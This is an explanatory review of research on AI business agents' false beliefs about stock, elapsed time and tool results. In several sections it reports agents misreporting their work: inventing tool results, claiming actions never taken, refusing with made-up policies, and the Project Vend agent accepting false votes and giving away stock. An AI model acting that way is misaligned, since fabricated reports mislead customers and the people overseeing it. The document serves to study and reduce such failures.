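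Every conversation comes in three versions, identical except for the length of the pause before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which there was clear agreement. People preferred a new lookup in 1,112 of them and a direct answer in 1,904. A model's score is the average of two success rates:

score = ½ × (share of lookup cases in which it calls the tool + share of direct-answer cases in which it does not)

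A model that always calls the tool gets everything right in the first group and nothing in the second, so it scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

When the messages had no timestamps, the three versions looked identical to the models, and the best of the 18 scored just over 55 per cent. Even when every message began with the date and time, no model scored above 65 per cent. Most models called tools more often, whether or not people thought a call was necessary. The reasoning of the Qwen3 models, which the researchers could read, included a timestamp in only about 1 to 3 per cent of cases.

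Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models estimate the age of information by the number of turns since they received it. This would mislead an agent in a vending simulation, where a single tool call can skip to the next morning and yesterday's stock count may be only two messages old.

The score does not directly measure how often a model would report phantom deliveries, because it penalises needless checks as well as missing ones. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and training can help a great deal. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose actions that depend on elapsed time, such as what to do when a background job may or may not have finished. The model chose correctly in about 99 per cent of cases when the prompt included the time.

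### Reading the clock without using it

An agent that checks the time also has to act on it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, using 940 responses from five models. In a typical case, the user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the conversation notes include instructions to fast and rest beforehand. On 5 June, 30 days after the appointment date, the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The record doesn't show whether the check-up took place.

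Before 6 May, the agent should treat the check-up as upcoming. Afterwards, it should drop the preparations but recognise that it does not know whether the user went. Similarly, when an order's due date has passed without an arrival notice, the agent does not know whether the goods arrived.

The agents had a clock tool, and four of the five models almost always used it when nobody had told them the date. But in 42 of the 92 answers given after the clock showed that the appointment time had passed, the agent still treated the appointment as upcoming. The error rate varied widely by model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 answers and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21, so this weakness may disappear in newer models.

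The same four models each answered at least 69 of 70 simple date questions correctly. The researchers also examined 346 responses in which the agent had the current date and its reasoning was visible. The agent treated the appointment as upcoming in 120 of them, although in 116 of those 120 its reasoning had already stated that the date had passed.

These are state-tracking errors under the log test, because the model had the fact and contradicted it. However, the fact was still in the context window, and the model had written it shortly before answering.

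Giving the agent more help reduced the error. The table compares answers to the same cases with and without help:

| Help given | Treated as upcoming without help | Treated as upcoming with help |
|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| Clock reading supplied before the answer | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Statement that the appointment date has passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

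The statement in the last row eliminated one error but may have encouraged another. Of the 189 answers that the researchers could classify in that condition, 102 (54 per cent) contained words associated with a completed event, although the agent had no evidence that the appointment had taken place. Agents in the 2025 vending simulation made a similar mistake when they assumed that goods had arrived because the due date had passed. The 54 per cent probably overstates how often agents made false assumptions, because Su and colleagues searched for particular words and so also counted hedged mentions, such as a remark that the user may already have gone.

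### Memories that later events overturn

If a supplier writes that a flood has closed its warehouse, an agent expecting 40 cans from there should stop counting on the due date, even if the supplier doesn't mention the order. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested models on this kind of inference in *STALE*, using conversations between a user and a personal assistant.

In one example, a user says that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The second statement does not contradict the first, but the assistant should no longer suggest cycling. The benchmark has 400 such cases, hidden in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. Each case has three separate questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). The second takes the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan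 for the bike that the user rides every day. The third asks for help that depends on the new situation, such as a commuting plan for the week, without mentioning the bike or the leg.

The best model answered only 55.2 per cent of all the questions correctly. When a question contained an outdated assumption, models often accepted it, much as the shop agents in Andon Labs' *Safety Report* accepted questions about a pricing team that did not exist. Chao and colleagues also found that systems could retrieve the new evidence and still give advice suited to the old situation. An agent can therefore answer a direct question about its stock correctly and still make plans based on outdated information.

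Some of STALE's cases are debatable. In one, the assistant is expected to infer that the user has left Portland from a desert scorpion found in their boot during a spell of dry heat. The user might have been on holiday, so an assistant that kept the old address would be cautious rather than confused. The arrival emails in the vending simulation required no such inference because they stated that the products were there. STALE therefore helps explain why an agent might miss an indirect sign of delay, but it does little to explain why one would overlook an arrival notice.

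### Ordering as if nothing were on its way

Researchers have long used the beer game to study how people handle goods on order. Four players, usually a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer, form a supply chain in which each orders from the next. Orders and shipments arrive after a delay. Players pay for every unit they hold and for every unit they owe a customer, with units owed usually charged at twice the rate. Small changes in what customers buy tend to grow into large swings in the orders that reach the manufacturer, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

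According to a summary in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), the psychological cause of swings in orders is that players do not fully count the goods they have ordered but not received. They see an empty shelf, order, see that it is still empty and order again. The economist John Sterman demonstrated this in 1989. In a later experiment, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue told players how customer demand varied and removed other practical causes of the swings, but players still undercounted the goods on order.

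A player who counts everything can follow the same rule as the stock-control program in AutoVend, adding any units owed to customers to the order. One more unit in hand then lowers the order by one, and so does one more unit on order. This gives researchers a way to measure the bias. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, had DeepSeek and GPT models play all four roles for 20 rounds, with 32 games in each set-up, and fitted this equation to their orders:

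Oₜ = a₀ + a_I Iₜ₋₁ + a_R Rₜ + a_S Sₜ + a_N Nₜ + aₜ t + ε

Here Oₜ is the agent's order in round t, Iₜ₋₁ is its stock at the end of the previous round, Rₜ is the order it receives from its customer, Sₜ is the shipment it receives and Nₜ is the total it has on order. The term in t allows for a trend over the game, and ε is the part of the order the equation doesn't explain. The coefficients a_I and a_N measure how much the agent's order changes with one more unit in hand or on order, respectively. Both are −1 for a player who follows the rule exactly. If a player counts all the stock in hand but only half the units on order, a_I is still −1 but a_N is −0.5. The bias therefore appears as an a_N that is less negative than a_I (a_N > a_I).

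The researchers found this pattern in all 24 combinations of model family, team and information, including teams made up entirely of GPT-5. They conclude that language models share the human bias, but they publish only p-values for this comparison, not coefficients, so the agents may have ignored most of the goods on order or only a small part.

The agents may also not have seen all of their outstanding orders. The published prompt tells each agent to rely on its demand, inventory, backlog and "arriving deliveries", and the paper describes the message for each round as the complete prompt. If "arriving deliveries" left out orders that the supplier had not yet shipped, the agent could not have counted those orders. Part of the apparent bias would then be due to missing information.

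Other experiments suggest different reasons for erratic orders. In a typical series from *MANGO Arena* (2026), one retailer agent ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. Yet the agents reasoned that "current stock and incoming shipments should cover demand", which suggests they were counting goods in transit but reacting in bursts. Caution can also inflate orders. When Joo and colleagues warned agents that a typhoon might close a port, the agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a benchmark chain that stocked up in proportion to the risk.

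Underweighting goods on order is the opposite error to a phantom delivery, but both can lead to a wrong order. In an invented example, a shop sells four cans a day and aims to have 20. On the morning of day 1 it has four in storage, and the 16 due that morning are delayed until the morning of day 4. A local wholesaler can deliver the next morning at a higher price, and the shop needs eight cans from it to cover days 2 and 3.

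| What the agent believes | Cans in storage | Cans on the way | Order to wholesaler | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 4 | 16, due on day 4 | 8 | No lost sales or surplus |
| The 16 cans have arrived | 20 | 0 | 0 | Eight lost sales |
| Nothing is on order | 4 | 0 | 16 | Eight cans too many |

The beer-game bias therefore cannot explain why an agent would send someone to load cans that are still on a truck.

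### Shipments that never arrive

In the example, the standard rule would also order nothing, because 4 + 16 already equals the target of 20. The rule counts a can that is three days away the same as one in the storeroom. This works well enough when deliveries arrive on schedule, but the formula does not account for deliveries that don't.

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,320 ordering problems, some using real sales data from the clothing chain H&M. In a third of the problems, each order was equally likely to arrive after one, two or three periods, or never. Nobody told the agent when an order was lost.

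In one case, for a strap top, a standard formula recommended ordering nothing in period 10 because it counted 936 units as on their way. Several of those shipments had not arrived after four or more periods, so Gemini 3 Flash, which could see and overrule the recommendation, treated them as lost. That left 390 units, and it ordered 210 more. It was right to write the shipments off, since orders in this setting arrived within three periods or not at all. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku had wrongly reached the same conclusion about its own goods after a single early check.

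Gemini's instructions helped it by explaining that the formula could not detect lost orders, which indicated what kind of mistake to look for. Gemini also estimated a shortfall of about 300 units but did not fully follow through on that estimate. Baek and colleagues chose the case to illustrate a strength. In a separate classroom experiment with 69 people, the model sometimes missed lost orders and followed the formula, and participants corrected it by ordering more.

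Average results support the idea that Gemini coped better with lost orders than the formula did. Each score is profit as a share of what a shop would make if it met all demand and never had anything left over. When orders could go missing, the formula alone scored 0.154, Gemini alone 0.353, and Gemini with the formula's advice 0.385. But when every order took exactly four periods to arrive, Gemini did much worse on its own than when it only forecast demand and left the ordering to the formula. Gemini seems to have been better at detecting that something had gone wrong than at routine counting.

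Models can also handle the timing of deliveries correctly when they write the ordering rule instead of placing the orders. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol designed a rule that calculates how much usable stock will be left just before a new order arrives. In the 20-can example, the rule would give zero for the morning of day 2. An agent that mistakes cans on a truck for cans in storage may therefore understand the difference but fail to apply it.

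### Separating diagnosis from action

An agent with empty shelves may not have known it was running short, or may have known and done the wrong thing. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simulation to tell these cases apart. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. It cannot directly observe six conditions that affect the business, such as port congestion, a supplier's health and the level of demand. It sees only symptoms, such as how many days ships wait for a berth. Every weekly report lists its stock in hand and its orders in transit, with estimated arrival dates, so the agent does not have to remember them.

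To measure what the agent perceives, the simulation makes it write down its reasons every week before it can order. A second language model reads only these reasons and lists the problems the agent says are happening. The researchers then compare the list with what was really happening.

To measure what the agent does with its knowledge, they compare its costs with those of two programs. One always orders up to a fixed target and ignores the symptoms. The other receives the same weekly reports as the agent and updates the probability of each hidden condition, using the method that Kaelbling and colleagues described for robots. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action. The agent's skill is

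skill = (cost of simple program − cost of agent) / (cost of simple program − cost of probability program)

In one run, the simple program spent $9,101, the probability program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Sonnet's skill was therefore 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means that the agent would have saved money by ignoring the symptoms. Each model played 50 different scenarios once:

| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average skill | Diagnosed problem weeks with a stock shortage |
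|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

The models detected problems about equally well, usually within a week, but differed greatly in how well they dealt with them. The two with negative scores had relatively few shortages and, judging by the logs, probably overspent on protection. Deb and Krishnan warn against reading the last column as a measure of inaction. Every model ran short more often in the problem weeks it diagnosed than in those it missed, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to manage.

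The measure of perception is also fairly crude, because an agent gets credit for naming port congestion even if it badly misjudges how long the congestion will last. Some of what looks like a failure to act may therefore be a false belief about timing. The probability program has an advantage in judging timing because it is given the true odds of each problem starting and ending, while the models get only a description in words.

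One of Claude Sonnet 5's logs shows something very close to a phantom delivery. In week 22 the port had been congested for over a month and the agent had nothing in stock. It wrote that it had 104 units in transit, enough for four or five weeks, and placed no new order by sea. It expected the units to arrive in weeks 23 to 25, although it noted in the same passage that ships were waiting 15 days for a berth. The goods came all at once when the port cleared in week 25.

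Sonnet mistakenly treated goods that it could not yet sell as protection against running out. This was not a phantom delivery, because Sonnet correctly tracked that it had no stock and that the goods were still on their way. A sea order takes at least three weeks, so only air freight could have filled the shelves before the port cleared. The excerpt is therefore better evidence of how Sonnet counted its stock than of the effect of that one decision.

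An agent can therefore act as if its goods had arrived while correctly stating that they have not. A log that shows only what the agent did or failed to do, such as not placing an order, is not enough to diagnose a false belief. The 2025 instructions to load cans that had not arrived are stronger evidence, because an agent has little reason to send someone for goods it knows are still in transit.

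The experiments make it plausible that state-tracking errors prolong phantom deliveries, since a model may read a correction and still follow its old plan. They explain less about how a phantom delivery begins, because on the morning of the due date the agent often has only an unchecked forecast and no newer information to lose track of.

None of these studies tests that morning directly. A researcher could copy an agent's log just before it restocks and, in one copy, add an email announcing a two-day delay. If agents mostly lose track of facts, many should try to load the goods despite the email. If they mostly assume that goods arrive on the due date, they should make the mistake without the email and wait when they have it.

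## How often agents invent results: labelled logs and tool-failure experiments

In the experiments on elapsed time and goods on order, agents often failed to use true information they had. An agent can also report information it never received, as Luna did when it claimed to have ordered tea. Nobody has published a count of such invented reports in business logs. Researchers have counted them in other kinds of work by labelling errors in thousands of logs and by breaking tools on purpose to see what agents report.

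### Inventing, forgetting and guessing in office software

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, gave nine models 224 office tasks in working copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file store Box and the project tracker Linear. The researchers compared the data in each copy before and after a run, so they knew whether a file that an agent claimed to have created really existed. To find out why runs went wrong, they had a language model look for 31 types of error in about 4,000 logs. Four of their definitions correspond closely to the explanations in the log test:

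| Label | What the agent does | Nearest explanation in the log test |
|---|---|---|
| State hallucination | Makes up a fact, such as that a file now exists | Invented observation |
| Action hallucination | Claims an action that is not in the log | Invented observation |
| State-tracking error | Forgets earlier actions, repeats them or ignores new information | State-tracking error |
| Assumption error | Guesses without checking first | Unverified assumption |

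Inventing is hard to distinguish from guessing. The labelling instructions separate an agent that guesses from one that asserts an invented fact as known truth, but agents often state their guesses as fact. If an agent writes "The 40 cans are in storage" on the due date without checking, either label could apply. The log test avoids this problem because it depends on whether the agent reported an observation, such as a stock count, that never took place.

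The published counts merge these labels into broader groups. Hallucinations of all kinds, except made-up values in commands, appeared in 36.8 per cent of 3,955 runs, ranging from 12.3 per cent for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 61.7 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. State-tracking errors and assumptions both fall under "reasoning failures", which appeared in 53.6 per cent of runs, but that group covers 16 types of error, including bad arithmetic and misreading "not". One run can also count in both groups. The totals therefore can't show whether agents forgot facts more often than they invented them.

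Giving agents the relevant software documentation lowered the share of runs with hallucinations by 21.2 percentage points. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a hub, a kind of shared collection in Box, and add eight files to it. Without the documentation, it tried the wrong command, and the software returned empty fields but no error message. The agent then claimed it had created the hub, added the files and verified the result. With the documentation, it did all three.

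An agent can also lose track of a fact and then invent a replacement. Gemini 3 Flash opened a Slack conversation and received its ID, but two steps later it used a different ID that it had made up. By the log test, this began as a state-tracking error because the correct ID was in the log, though Pysklo and colleagues present it as a hallucination. The payment account that Claudius invented in Project Vend may also have begun as a state-tracking error.

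### False assumptions in long tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how agents fail as their tasks get longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and sorted the failures into seven categories.

By their definition, an agent makes a false assumption when it treats a pattern from past experience as always true without checking that it holds in the current task. One agent assumed that certain files belonged to the user and never looked up the owner. Another assumed that every database table had a creation-date column and kept inventing similar column names. The vending agents' belief that goods due today must be in storage fits this definition well.

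A single imagined delivery could fit three of Wang and colleagues' seven categories, because the agent's later mistakes may be classed differently from the first. They would call continued planning around the missing goods an accumulation of earlier errors, and a failure to notice that the goods have since arrived an environment error.

False assumptions, limited memory and forgotten instructions together made up 27.5 per cent of the failures, so false assumptions alone made up at most that share. If an agent failed in a tenth of its runs, the three categories together would affect fewer than 3 per cent of all its runs. The paper inconsistently describes its roughly 3,100 records as all its runs in one place and as failed runs in another.

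Wang and colleagues also argue that a false assumption lasts because the agent commits to it early, reuses it at each step and takes its intermediate results as confirmation. Its reasoning stays consistent while drifting away from the facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's response to the daily fee followed this pattern. Once it had assumed that its business was closed, it took each charge as further proof of theft. The paper does not measure this effect. To test the explanation, someone could plant a false assumption at different points in a task and count the steps until the agent checks it.

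### How reliable the labels are

Language models did most of the labelling in both studies. Wang and colleagues compared their labels with people's using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures reached a kappa of 0.61, while the model and one person reached 0.84 on 40 failures. If pₑ were 20 per cent (an invented figure), the experts would have agreed about 69 per cent of the time, and the model and the person about 87 per cent.

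The higher figure shows that the model labelled failures much as that one person did, but not who was right where experts disagree. The forty failures were also spread over seven categories, fewer than six per category on average, which is too few to tell how well the model recognises false assumptions in particular.

The labels from Pysklo and colleagues rest on weaker evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the nine models under test, produced them, and the researchers report no comparison with human labels. The labelling model saw each run's score next to that of a better run, so it may have searched harder for errors when the score was low. It had to quote an excerpt for every error, which is a useful safeguard for some errors but not for inventions, because confirming that an agent never did the stock count it claimed requires checking the whole log.

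People can miss inventions too, even when they agree with each other. For *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) had three people mark the answers in 100 logs as right or wrong, and their agreement was high (kappa 0.877). Gurram also wrote a program that worked out what the tools should have returned and compared the answers with that. The program's verdict differed from the annotators' majority verdict 18 times in the 85 logs it could check. A review of the true tool results showed that the program was right in 16 of these cases, and the other two were unclear.

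In eight of the 18, the agent ran no tool but described a plausible result, and the annotators accepted it. They could compare the result only with a task description, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they could not tell that a temperature was made up. A shop's customers are in much the same position when an agent tells them their order is on its way.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

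Labelled logs show that agents invent things, but not what prompts them to do so. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied one possible trigger, tool failure, using 1,024 questions that each required an exact value only a tool could supply, such as the number of units of a product in stock. The agent had to call the tool, but every call returned the same unusable result, so the right response was to report the failure.

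The main agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, with an instruction to base its answer on the value that the tool returned. A larger Gemini model sorted the responses into four groups:

- an honest report of the failure
- a refusal with a made-up reason, such as a policy that does not exist
- a value with a warning that it may be wrong
- a value with no warning

Sethi and colleagues call the second and fourth groups dishonest, although they did not test whether the model knew it was wrong. The fourth group includes agents that invent a bank balance, but also agents that repeat a garbled value such as "#Zx!!" as the balance or read missing data as zero. The labels matched those of a single human annotator in 94 per cent of the relevant cases, but that check covered only 30 responses in all.

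The main results leave out 336 questions that asked for something the tool was not designed to provide, because a refusal might then be truthful. Of the remaining 688 responses, 97 (14.10 per cent) were dishonest, and all but one of those gave a value. The rate depended almost entirely on how the tool failed:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | 0% |
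| "OK", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", but no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", but without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "OK", but out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| "OK", but unreadable | 23.3% |
| "OK", but with the value blacked out | 45.3% |

The overall rate therefore depends partly on the mix of failures. The test used eight kinds equally often, two with an error message and six without. The average rate for the six without an error message is about 19 per cent.

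A silent failure could easily cause a false belief about stock. If an inventory tool returns no data and the agent reads this as zero stock, it may order goods it already has. The log would show a real inventory call just before the order, so anyone applying the log test would have to read what the call returned as well as confirm that the agent made it.

Agents also have trouble catching results that look normal but answer the wrong question. In a separate experiment, Gurram secretly changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester. When the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3 to 71.0 per cent. It was rare for an agent to notice the problem and repeat the call correctly.

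Instructions also affect how often agents invent values. The rate was 10.17 per cent when the prompt did not mention tool results. Sethi and colleagues then examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found that none explains what to do when a tool fails. With the prompt from one of them, CrewAI, 24.67 per cent of responses were dishonest. This figure is not directly comparable with 14.10 per cent, because the researchers showed the model a recorded tool result instead of letting it call the tool, and included the 336 questions that the 14.10 per cent figure excludes.

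Their remedy is a prompt instruction that requires the agent to write a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED before it answers. The agent must choose FAILED if the tool did not return a usable value. This reduced dishonest responses from 97 (14.10 per cent) to six (0.87 per cent). Ninety-two responses went from dishonest to honest, and one went from honest to dishonest.

Two other instructions told the agent to verify the tool's result but did not name a failure state, and they left 4.51 and 6.54 per cent of responses dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly lacked a permitted alternative to answering. That is plausible, but some of the improvement may come from telling the agent what to look for, because their remedy also lists what counts as a failure, including empty results, blacked-out values and unreadable text. The remedy helped less with CrewAI's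 prompt, where it lowered the rate of dishonest responses from 28.29 to 6.09 per cent on a separate set of questions.

The experiment does not measure false alarms. The tool fails on every question, so an agent that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. In a shop, an agent that rejected accurate stock counts might delay restocking or order too much.

### Answers written before the tool runs

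An agent can also report a result when no tool has run. Gurram measured this in 13 models that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The share of runs with an invented result ranged from 0 per cent for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5 per cent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. These are low estimates, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

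Most of the inventions arose from the way the harness read the model's output. Suppose a user asks for the temperature in Mumbai:

1. The harness gives the model the question and a list of tools. The model should write an action, receive the result and then write its final answer.
2. The model writes an action that calls the weather tool. Nothing makes it stop there, so it goes on to write a final answer in the same output, with a temperature that seems likely.
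3. The harness looks for a final answer before it looks for an action. It finds one, gives it to the user and ends the run.
4. The weather tool never runs.

The commercial models made no tool call in 469 runs, and in 462 of these they wrote an action and a final answer together. Hermes probably failed in the same way, but Gurram did not have step-by-step logs for the open models to confirm it.

The overall rate is the product of two shares:

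rate = share of runs with no tool call × share of those runs with an invented result

The counts below come from the language model that flagged inventions. They give higher rates than the rule did for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Hermes and GPT-4.1 mini, and the same rates for the other two models.

| Model | Runs with no tool call | Invented results in those runs | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 190 of 200 | 131 of 190 | 65.5% |
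| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 200 | 97 of 126 | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 120 of 200 | 29 of 120 | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 of 200 | 28 of 30 | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2 of 200 | 1 of 2 | 0.5% |

GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini invented results at almost the same overall rate, but for opposite reasons. GPT-4o mini often didn't run a tool, but it usually didn't claim a result when that happened. GPT-4.1 mini nearly always ran a tool, but when it didn't, it almost always made up the result.

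The rates depend on the model, since all 13 models used the same harness and their results differed widely. They also depend on the harness. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61 per cent of runs in this harness, but in 93.5 per cent when it used its built-in format for tool calls. In this harness, it invented results in two-thirds of the runs where it didn't call a tool. If that share stayed the same with the built-in format, its overall rate would fall from 26 to about 4 per cent.

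A developer could remove much of the problem without changing the model, by making it stop after each action or by rejecting any answer given before the action has run. Using real tools instead of simulated ones made little difference. In a smaller trial on a different set of tasks, four OpenAI models invented results in 13.8 per cent of runs with simulated tools and 11.6 per cent with real ones.

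### Which business cases these experiments resemble

The phantom deliveries in the 2025 vending simulation do not match either experiment well. When an agent tried to load goods that had not arrived, the sub-agent reported an error. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, the main agent never invented a value after an error message. Similarly, the vending agents did not claim that the restocking had worked, but they explained the failure wrongly, deciding that the supplier had cheated them or that the system had broken down. The agents in those tests almost never made up a reason, but they only had to answer one question, whereas a vending agent had to keep running its business for hundreds of messages.

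The vending agents' original mistake was to assume that the goods had arrived. They did not call a tool to check or claim that they had. Sethi and colleagues forced their agents to call a tool, and Gurram counted agents that reported results they did not have, so neither measured how often an agent acts on a guess without checking.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's recovery in the vending simulation is a closer match, because the model may have described checking its inbox without doing so. This is more plausible because the same model ran no tool in 95 per cent of its runs in the table above. But the vending simulation used a different harness, and Gemini must have made some real tool calls there, since its restocking worked.

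An o3-mini agent spent about 1,300 messages announcing that it would move to the next day, without making the tool call to do so. The harness treated the missing call as a mistake and sent a reminder instead of accepting the text as a final answer. This stopped the agent from ending its run with an invented result, but it did not get the agent working again.

Several statements from the real shops fit the definition of an action hallucination: GPT-5's nonexistent shopping-cart script, Luna's order of tea and the safety report that gpt-oss-20b claimed to have emailed. Sethi and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b, and its fabrication rate rose by 15.33 percentage points when the prompt included an instruction to base its answer on the tool's result. In the shop, however, the model had no tool for fetching the report, and it had that information.

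Newer agents' problems with stock partly fit the distinction between reported and silent failures. Kimi K3 stopped when the AutoVend simulator refused its restocking requests. GPT-5.5 got no warning that some of its ibuprofen was missing, and it never noticed the shortfall. The comparison is loose, because GPT-5.5's delivery notice contained a correct, usable number.

The false order statuses in Andon Labs' office machines could be the most common business example of invented results, but the published report does not include the logs needed to tell. If the agent wrote a lookup and an answer together, it failed in the way Gurram describes, and a change to the harness might fix it. That change would not help if the agent never tried to look up the order, because the harness would have had no action to run.

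## Attempts to prevent or correct false beliefs

If a remedy aimed at one cause makes an error rarer, that cause becomes more likely, provided the remedy would have worked less well against the other possible causes. For example, Sethi and colleagues removed most false reports by giving agents an explicit way to report a tool failure, which suggests that many of the agents had lacked one.

A remedy can be very effective without helping to identify the cause of a false belief. Suppose a researcher who cannot see the logs thinks it equally likely that agents load cans too early because they lose track of delay emails or because they never check. In this invented example, changing the harness to keep every delay email at the top of the context window has an 80 per cent chance of working if the cause is forgetting and a 10 per cent chance if it is a missing check. If the change works, the odds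 become eight to one in favour of forgetting. If the harness instead counted the stock before every restock and showed the agent the result, that might have a 90 per cent chance of working in either case, so its success would leave the odds even.

A change that prevents an error also may not reveal its cause, because it may only remove the opportunity for the error. Overnight deliveries would have prevented most early restocks in the 2025 vending simulation, but the agents would still have assumed that goods arrive by morning. A failed remedy doesn't rule out the cause it was meant to address, either. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's daily summaries could not have made up for forgetting, because it never reread them.

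### Project Vend's second phase

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on the second phase of its office shop. The company thought its agent, Claudius, had probably struggled in the first phase because it lacked proper tools. In the second phase, Claudius had a system for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and its inventory always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also set itself reminders, check websites with a browser, and send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered.

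Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests for new products with low prices and over-optimistic delivery times. In the second, Anthropic prompted it to check both with its research tools before giving a quote. The quoted prices and waits tended to increase, but they became more realistic. Anthropic ranks this among its most effective changes and compares it to the checklists that help company staff avoid familiar mistakes.

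The improvement fits the idea that Claudius had been making unverified assumptions. But Claudius got a browser in the same phase. Before that it could only search the web, so some of its bad quotes may have been guesses about facts it had no good way to look up.

Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions and opened shops in New York and London. It kept revising the system throughout, so there was no clear boundary between the phases. Its staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Anthropic published profits but no count of false statements about orders or stock, so the shop could have become more profitable without Claudius's beliefs becoming much more accurate.

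Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions, but this probably did little good. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Seymour, and notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

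Seymour also got the business's figures wrong. In one message, it put revenue so far at $2,649.20, the target at $15,000 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, but the gap was $12,350.80. Seymour may have subtracted wrongly or combined figures from different times. The two agents sometimes drifted into grandiose conversation overnight, and in one exchange Seymour credited the business with an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Anthropic eventually stopped these conversations with firmer prompts.

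Claudius formed a clearer false belief when staff voted on a name for the manager. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee claimed that everyone in their part of the company had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people running the trial had to give the job back to Seymour.

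If Claudius could have asked the voters, it made an unverified assumption when it accepted the block of votes. Its announcement looks more like a state-tracking error, because Claudius mistook a vote about a name for an election. Better records of orders and costs could not have prevented either mistake.

Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. The giveaway is not necessarily a failure of the new tools, since the reporters tried both set-ups. It also need not involve a false belief, because an agent can give away stock while knowing what it has.

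### Writing down what the agent believes

Order records store facts about a business, but the agent's own conclusions are scattered through its history. Some researchers therefore make the agent keep a written account of what it currently believes. They have tested this mostly outside business, on household tasks, text games, software faults and medical cases.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, describe a method called Progression of States. The agent chooses each action from a written belief with four parts:

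B = (W, G, Δᴱ, Δᴬ)

W is the agent's account of the world, G is its goal, Δᴱ lists what it still needs to find out, and Δᴬ lists what it still needs to do. For the 40 cans, W might contain "in transit, according to the supplier's confirmation", Δᴱ "have the cans arrived?" and Δᴬ "fill the empty slot". Each statement about the world includes its source and a confidence level, which makes it harder for the agent to mistake a due date for a delivery.

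After each action, the agent drafts an update. The same language model, in a separate role called the Belief Sentinel, then checks the changes for entries that contradict each other, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed, or that conflict with what the agent has observed. The agent considers these objections and revises the draft before adopting it.

An agent's beliefs can pass this audit while it gets nowhere. Luo and colleagues call this "belief trapping", a term for stalled progress rather than for a false belief. To detect it, their software looks at the last eight updates and calculates a health score:

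H = 1 − max [P × max(S, R)]

P is the share of initial gaps that never closed, S is the share of updates that brought no progress, and R measures how often the agent's beliefs returned to an earlier state. The software calculates the part in square brackets separately for the two lists of gaps and uses the higher result. It classifies the agent as trapped if H is 0.25 or less.

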